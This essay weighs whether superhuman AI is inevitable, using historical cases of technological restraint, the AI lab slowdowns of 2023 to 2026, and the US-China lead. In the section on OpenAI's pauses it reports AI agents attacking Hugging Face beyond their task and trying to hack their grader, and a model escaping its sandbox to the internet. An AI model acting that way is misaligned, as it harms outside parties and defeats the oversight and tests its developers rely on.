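The Soviet test started an argument in Washington about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged an all-out effort to build one, according to Time's *THE ATOM*. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, for advice. Oppenheimer later had to defend their answer at his security hearing.

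The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, but no member favoured an all-out effort. Six members wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They accepted that the Russians might build one anyway, but argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter them from doing so and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. The report still recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

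The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had said that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi expected other countries to be able to detect a test. A country could therefore cheat for a while, but it probably couldn't secretly develop a weapon it could rely on.

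President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Within four days, a Soviet committee met to discuss how to speed up its own hydrogen bomb, and in February the Soviet government ordered one for 1954, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. But it had already ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, well over a year before the Americans had their argument, as Goncharov shows in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of American research, which their leaders took as a sign that the Americans might be about to make major advances. Each government was responding to what it thought the other was doing, without waiting for the other to decide.

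The United States tested a large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of its own design in August 1953. When the Americans set off another huge explosion in March 1954, Soviet physicists realised that a much better design must exist. They found it within about two months and tested it in November 1955. *The Riddle of the Third Idea* leaves open whether they found the design unaided, but knowing that a problem has a solution greatly helps in solving it. The case supports the weak reading of the inevitability premise, that somebody would eventually have built the bomb. It counts against the strong reading, because American successes probably led the Soviets to their best design sooner.

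Historians often put the American lead in developing the hydrogen bomb at ten months. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts it at three years, because the 1953 Soviet bomb was not comparable to the American device. Even a three-year lead did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union.

In 1975 the physicist Herbert York, who had run an American weapons laboratory, assessed the danger the United States would have faced if Truman had taken the committee's advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb. His Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, calls the committee's opposition "basically correct". Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas made the first Soviet hydrogen bomb possible, was more sympathetic to the Americans who had wanted to build it. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he thought the Soviet side would have seen American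 restraint as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and taken advantage of it.

York and Sakharov could both be right. The Soviets might have built the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back, and the United States might still have been safe, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and a good chance of detecting a Soviet test. Someone who wants to hold back superhuman AI would need equivalents of both safeguards, but a lab can finish training a dangerous system without producing anything a rival could detect from another continent.

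### What being first was worth

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computing did not gain a lasting lead. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, but Toyota caught up. The pioneers of computing were mostly British and American, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

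Alexander accepts that nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country that is behind in stealth bombers just has slightly worse bombers. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI. The exception would be recursive self-improvement so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. In that case, he argues, nobody would have time to correct the system's faults between versions, and the winner would probably lose control of it.

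This is a good reply to people who say both that AI is too ordinary a technology to need special precautions and that losing the race would be a disaster. It is less convincing against someone who expects AI to improve very quickly over two or three years, which might be slow enough to keep some control but fast enough to leave rivals far behind.

Alexander's examples also compare developed countries with one another. Britain industrialised first, and its lead in steam power and manufacturing helped it rule a large part of the world. Countries that fell far enough behind often lost their independence. But Britain's lead over the countries it colonised was far larger than a lead of a few months over China would be.

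The atomic bomb is the strongest example of why being first matters, though the American monopoly lasted only four years. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan but did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the monopoly, which is partly why competitors in a technology race care who wins.

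### Biological weapons, gene splicing and cloning

People who call AGI inevitable usually mean that it is too useful not to build. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, goes further and derives AGI's inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics, according to Obsolete's *human level ai is not inevitable*. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argues that inevitability "is a choice, not a physical law," and counters both claims with a list of technologies that people have held back.

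Biological weapons are the most instructive item on Sharpe's list. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, and the country destroyed its stocks. Sharpe admits that this was fairly easy, since biological weapons had no commercial value and the United States had better weapons. A treaty banning their development and stockpiling came into force in 1975.

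The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet leaders appear to have believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

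Race advocates can fairly say that the United States stopped, its rival carried on in secret, and the treaty failed to prevent it. Visible American restraint did not persuade the Soviets to stop, much as Sakharov would have predicted. Opponents of racing can reply that the United States has kept its promise for more than half a century without suffering for it, and that the huge Soviet programme never produced a decisive advantage. But the Americans were safe partly because they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hunter Ash worried that a country which held back from building superhuman AI would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

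In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. Researchers had a strong incentive to break the pause, because the field promised fame and, before long, an industry. They could have done the postponed experiments secretly, but they would have gained little from results they couldn't publish. Asilomar is a good precedent for slowing the development of a technology, but not for never building it. It also suggests that people will accept a pause more readily if they expect it to end.

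Restraint has lasted much longer with human cloning. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in almost thirty years, though a secret one would be hard to detect. The incentive was weak because few people want a clone, the first attempts might well have produced sick children, and anyone hoping to learn from the results would have to wait for the children to grow up.

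A related taboo was broken in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment put a few children at risk, and the rule against such work survived it. A rule against superhuman AI might not survive a single violation, so it would have to work better than this one did. It might also be easier to enforce, because a frontier lab needs enormous data centres, while He Jiankui needed only a small team.

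### Technologies that were tempting but not pursued

The research group AI Impacts has been looking for "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Holding back from superhuman AI would require similar restraint, except that an AI disaster might also kill the developers.

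AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated. The largest is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance to cool the planet. The group estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments it would need. The second is nuclear power. Some countries have given up benefits that the group estimates at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives saved a year, after local protests grew into national movements and accidents frightened voters. The third is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. The group estimates that not using them against COVID-19 led to 100,000 to a million deaths.

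If those estimates are even roughly right, restraint can do great harm. Ethics boards tend to get the blame when a trial hurts a volunteer, but not when people die because there was no trial. Anyone who cites these cases to show that we could stop building superhuman AI should accept that stopping was probably a mistake in some of them.

The group also lists candidates that it has not investigated, including airships, fracking in some countries and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some may not have been held back at all. Airships, for example, may have disappeared mainly because aeroplanes were better.

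The table compares the main cases and adds two from Sharpe's list, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | How visible a violation would be | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fear of a German bomb | Low in wartime | No restraint, even after the fear had gone |
| Hydrogen bomb | A far stronger weapon; fear of a Soviet one | Low during research, high at the first full test | About three months, from the committee's advice to Truman's order |
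| Biological weapons | Military only | Low, since civilian laboratories can hide the work | United States: since 1969. Soviet Union: none while it lasted |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Better weapons, but underground tests could replace them | High | Since 1963 for the two superpowers |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | A strategic advantage | Fairly high | Since 1967, as far as anyone knows |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific fame, later medicines | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Under a year for the pause; safety rules for longer |
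| Human cloning | Weak demand | Low unless someone announces a birth | Since 1997, with no confirmed clone |
| Geoengineering | Trillions of dollars a year, spread across the world | High at full scale | Since scientists proposed it in 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year in some countries | Very high | Italy: since a 1987 referendum. Germany: since a 2011 decision to close its plants |
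| Vaccine challenge trials | Faster vaccines | High, since trials need approval and volunteers | Tight limits in the United States since 1974 |

### How well the cases apply to AI

The most obvious objection is that AI is worth more than the technologies on Sharpe's list, and Sharpe accepts that its economic and military rewards may far exceed theirs. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that AI also makes money sooner. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, while nuclear power pays off slowly, so regulators of AI can expect more resistance.

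People have held back from geoengineering despite benefits worth trillions of dollars. But whoever did the work could not collect that money, because a cooler planet benefits everyone and nobody can charge the whole world for it. A company that owned a superhuman AI could charge for its use. Nuclear power did have owners who expected to profit, but the sums were about a thousand times smaller. None of these cases combines a reward in the trillions with someone able to collect it, so we can't infer from them whether people would hold back if both were present.

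AI may also be easier to hide. Sharpe expects checking compliance to be far harder than counting missile silos, partly because it is difficult to tell what a data centre is running. The closest match in the table is biological weapons, where the treaty failed, but the match is imperfect because a frontier lab's data centres are much easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. The Soviet case shows how badly a ban can go without inspectors, but it doesn't show that inspection would fail.

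The sample is biased too. AI Impacts set out to find cases of restraint, and Sharpe wanted to show that restraint is possible. Neither counted the technologies that people worried about and built anyway. There is also a bias in the other direction, because technologies that people gave up early leave few traces. Some present successes may also fail later. In 1975, restraint over biological weapons would have seemed to be working.

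"Whatever can be built will be built" is a universal claim, so one good counterexample refutes it, however we found the example. Human cloning is probably one, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 and the remaining obstacles are unlikely to be only technical. But one counterexample doesn't refute the claim that superhuman AI is 90% likely to arrive within twenty years. To test that, we would need to know how often people held back when the incentives were this strong, which we can't learn from a list of technologies that were held back, because it leaves out the ones that weren't.

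Sharpe himself raises two further doubts. Many of the agreements date from about 1963 to 1975, when conditions may have been unusually good for cooperation. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns also tried to hold back technology alone and fell behind.

He proposes that governments agree now on which warning signs should trigger a pause on all frontier AI, and that companies work on narrower systems in the meantime. He doesn't think a pause is feasible or quite warranted yet.

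Carl Shulman, a researcher whose arguments Sharpe had cited, commented on Sharpe's post that it left out the most important argument. If the United States slowed down alone, China would close the gap, and neither country would have time to spare for safety at the most dangerous moment. He supports an international agreement but compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once. Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways Shulman could be wrong: the other country might gain a large enough lead to take time to be careful, it might pause too because it felt less need to hurry, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Larks also proposed asking how good it would be if China paused, and then how many of the same benefits would follow if America did.

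Shulman thought the first two outcomes unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to keep closing.

The bomb programmes give each of them some support. Soviet scientists learned a great deal from the Americans, as Larks would expect of a follower, and would have had less to copy if the Americans had stopped earlier. But they also designed their own hydrogen bomb, and Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme after the Americans ended theirs. A follower that can do original work and distrusts the leader's reasons for stopping is likely to keep going.

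## What companies and governments did when some of them slowed down, 2023 to 2026

In 2026 two leading AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their work. If the strong version of the inevitability premise is right, this should not have affected when superhuman AI arrives, because their rivals would have carried on. The episode is the best test of that premise so far, but a poor one, because it lasted only a few months and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves.

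### Promises made and dropped

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No lab did so. Because the letter asked all of them to stop together, each could justify continuing by saying that the others had not stopped.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of the time could hardly deceive people or act on their own, so he thinks studying them to prepare for dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about alignment research but a weaker one about government, because legislators could have used the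 time whatever the models were like, and Amodei now gives public deliberation as one of his reasons for slowing down.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. When it released a model with third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had not published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old commitment. It also said its policy specified which abilities would trigger the fourth level, though the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised.

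In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This made the race argument company policy, and it meant Anthropic had promised least for a close race, when a pause would be hardest.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

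On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. That pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Later that month it paused training again, after a model broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the internet, as Landymore recounts. At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

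These pauses show that a company racing to be first can stop a training run and cancel a product. They are weaker evidence of whether it would give up a lead out of caution, because each followed a failure that OpenAI had found in its own systems. A company whose software has just attacked another firm has to worry about lawsuits and new laws as well as safety.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a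 network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether the lab kept its promises. Then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

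On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had slowed down. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the delay was at least six weeks, that no safety incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if its safety work had not gone well enough by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one model. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

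Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one.

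Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, into safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real slowdown than the new start date, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to take engineers off its main product.

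### Did anyone follow?

Rivals quickly matched the commitment that was easiest for them to make. Altman said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead keep new abilities from the public.

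Evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes what the labs have done but says they have stopped short of treating evaluators like employees because they have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators' work has still produced information that outsiders need. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

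It is less clear that any other company delayed its work because Anthropic had. OpenAI's pauses and Meta's delay of its Muse model came before Anthropic announced its own delay, and had other causes. Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding ability. The site is openly hostile to Amodei, but release dates are easy to check. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. According to the same report, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow this work without stopping it.

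Google's releases can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because Google must have trained those models before Anthropic told anyone about it. The releases therefore don't prove that rivals speed up when one lab slows. The models Google and the others choose to train during 2027 will be better evidence.

American political leaders rejected a slowdown almost at once. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump's view was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

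### Why short pauses prove little

Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started its next training run. Large projects often slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries, and a company that was going to be late anyway could describe the delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but outsiders could rule it out only if the evaluators saw the original schedule and were free to publish their findings.

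The delays were also small. A single good idea can move a lab's schedule by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If every four months a lab finishes a model that advances the frontier, the 14-day wait before using each one in research lengthens that cycle by at most 12%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by up to 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

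In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a broader objection. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and the sale went ahead in November. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

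Amodei partly agrees. In his second essay, he wrote that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he asked for laws that would let regulators block the training or use of an unsafe model.

The main lesson for the inevitability premise is only that a lab can choose to reach a given point later than it otherwise would. Its delay changes when that point is first reached only if the lab would have been first, or if the others wait too. Anthropic may have been in the lead in the autumn of 2026, but nobody can say whether it would have built superhuman AI before Google or OpenAI.

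### The China limit

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei as fearing that these projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided disaster they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

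He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. In his essay, he calls for tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against companies that copy American models without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has asked for similar measures in a paper that contrasts two versions of 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. These measures would also protect Anthropic's business from cheap competitors, which is a reason to check the claims about China carefully but not an argument against the measures.

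Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. But most estimates put the American lead at six or seven months, so by his own rule the United States could not slow down for that long alone. It would need a much larger lead, or China would have to slow down as well.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for relying on chip restrictions. It draws on a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips does not make it stop. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing.

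Getting China to slow down would be hard for a different reason. Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles. Compliance with this limit would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missiles but can't show what a data centre is running.

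Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the word "lead" too vague to support the argument. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A Chinese system that could attack American weapons without being detected would be a serious danger, but one that scored slightly higher on a test might not matter at all. Like Aguirre, he objects that the argument assumes the winner will control its AI, and he finds this odd coming from Amodei, who warns about losing control in the same essay. Amodei partly answers this by mentioning the risk that Chinese projects will lose control of their systems.

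Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build superhuman AI first. Thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his argument depends mostly on the rivalry with China. If he would still refuse, his real reasons are the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and he should defend those directly.

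### How large the American lead is

The research group Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, uses this figure as its baseline. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, China's best models now score about as well on dozens of tests as the best American models did six and a half months earlier.

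Epoch dates models by their public release, which may understate the lead. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the lead to account for this, which is a personal estimate.

The gap looks smaller on other measures. Qi, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that found a 2.7% difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models. Both figures can be right, because when the best models all score close to full marks, seven months of progress may add only a few points. A small difference in scores therefore doesn't mean that the trailing side is about to catch up.

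The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how far American labs should be ahead of Chinese ones, starting from computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how much models have improved with more computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that Chinese labs recover about six and a half months of this lead, or half, through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. It based this second estimate on the published results of distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

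The figures imply a simple rule. Going from equal computing power to a 16-fold advantage takes four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. For an advantage of *R* to 1, the lead from computing power alone is

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ *R*.

This gives a rough idea of what American labs would lose by giving up some of their computing power, if the lower level lasted long enough to have its full effect. The answer depends on whether distillation always recovers six and a half months or always recovers half the lead:

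| American advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | If distillation recovers 6.5 months | If it recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

American labs would therefore lose between a quarter and half of their present lead if they gave up half their computing power, and between half and all of it if they gave up three quarters. ChinaTalk likewise predicts that limits on computing power would use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it.

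None of these numbers is precise. The ChinaTalk article calls the evidence behind the distillation estimate useful but scarce, and says that other estimates are close to it but vary a good deal. The institute's result matches the gap Epoch measured, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that distillation explains the missing months. Chinese labs might also have closed the gap by using their chips more efficiently. The article calls this doubtful, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more of the efficient methods.

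### Would China slow down too?

If Chinese labs owe half their position to American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. ChinaTalk calls this way of keeping up "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort. Distillation is one form of it. Chinese labs can also adopt methods that American labs have already proved, buy the same training data for much less a few months later, and read research posts, and spies can steal secrets.

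Knowing that something can be done helps others do it, as Soviet physicists found with the hydrogen bomb. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that once someone has proved a method, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months. He added that China may not have enough people willing to take big risks on new approaches, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

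Anthropic's reports suggest that distillation happens on a huge scale. The company says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to stop this by hiding their models' full reasoning and watching for suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers now collect 90% to 99% less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new defences. The defences are weakest for programming, because a copier can still see the code a model writes and check it by running it.

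Chinese labs depend on American hardware too. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent time on chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model.

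How much an American slowdown would slow China depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose American labs start with a seven-month lead and work at half speed for a year, making six months' progress. If Chinese labs stay at full speed, they make twelve months' progress and finish the year one month behind. If they slow to three-quarters speed because they have less to copy, they make nine months' progress and finish four months behind.

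A complete American halt would be riskier. Chinese labs could close most of the seven-month gap at nearly full speed, because the American models they need are already on the market. They would have to advance on their own only after catching up. The drafting argument, that Chinese labs move quickly by following American ones, is therefore a stronger reason to expect that they wouldn't overtake American labs than that they wouldn't catch up.

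Labs could also keep developing models at the usual speed but release them later. If they held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose six months of fresh models to learn from, and ChinaTalk's author thinks the true gap would hold steady or even widen. The labs would lose sales, but the author doubts that Chinese companies would pick up all of those sales. The author acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. It would also do little about the dangers that worry Amodei most, since both the attack on Hugging Face and the use of AI to build better AI came from work inside the labs.

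Some people think the importance of copying is exaggerated. The blogger beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress and does not expect progress to slow substantially without them. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted technique which American companies now call theft. That argument is about whether Chinese labs have done anything wrong, not how much they depend on distillation.

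Recursive self-improvement could also make Chinese labs less dependent on American ones than they have been, because a lab whose own models do much of its research has less need to follow a leader. If Chinese labs reached that stage while American labs were observing a 90-day wait, they might gain ground without copying anyone. They would probably reach it later because they have a sixteenth of the computing power, but nobody has yet observed recursive self-improvement.

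### "But China"

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the main obstacle to an American slowdown is psychological. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, people can always use "get ahead first" to argue against regulating the speed of AI.

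She examines claims that people cite as evidence that China is about to catch up even though its models are behind. One is that China has abundant electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of that, and power can't make up for missing chips. Another is that China has more data. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so labs in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material. Specialised data increasingly drives progress, and China's industry in that area is at a very early stage.

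Her case is weaker on talent. She cites research finding that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But those people had already settled in the United States, so the figure is weak evidence about new graduates. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number are staying there to work. Qian can reply that this change would take too long to matter during a slowdown of a year or so, and she is probably right.

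American companies have had their own reasons to encourage the fear of falling behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear to 2017, when China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon began using it to argue against regulation. In 2018, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

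Some of the people who argued most loudly for winning the AI race have also wanted to sell China more chips. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted, but he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that such sales keep Chinese developers using American technology. He may be partly right, but selling China more chips is a strange policy for anyone who thinks a few months could decide the future of the world.

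People also use the China argument against rules that would hardly slow anyone down. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, recent American proposals would require the biggest companies to publish the rules their models follow, adopt a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help to kill large numbers of people. The post calls these requirements relatively cheap, and they would certainly cost less than a six-week delay in training.

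### What Chinese officials and researchers have said

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans realise. According to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a safety framework released under the guidance of China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A version released a year later warned of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control.

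They have not concluded that China should slow down. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at the top Chinese labs see the end of the world as a problem for richer competitors. They say they are months or more behind, and that the systems people fear do not exist in China yet. A lab that is behind can reasonably think this way, and so can a government that suspects the leader's motives. Experts quoted by Qi described the American talk of slowing down as an attempt to contain China. One, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to widen the lead while slowing down.

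In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further than the regulators had, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China scholar Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about the danger. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superhuman AI, which would explain why they seem less worried than their American counterparts.

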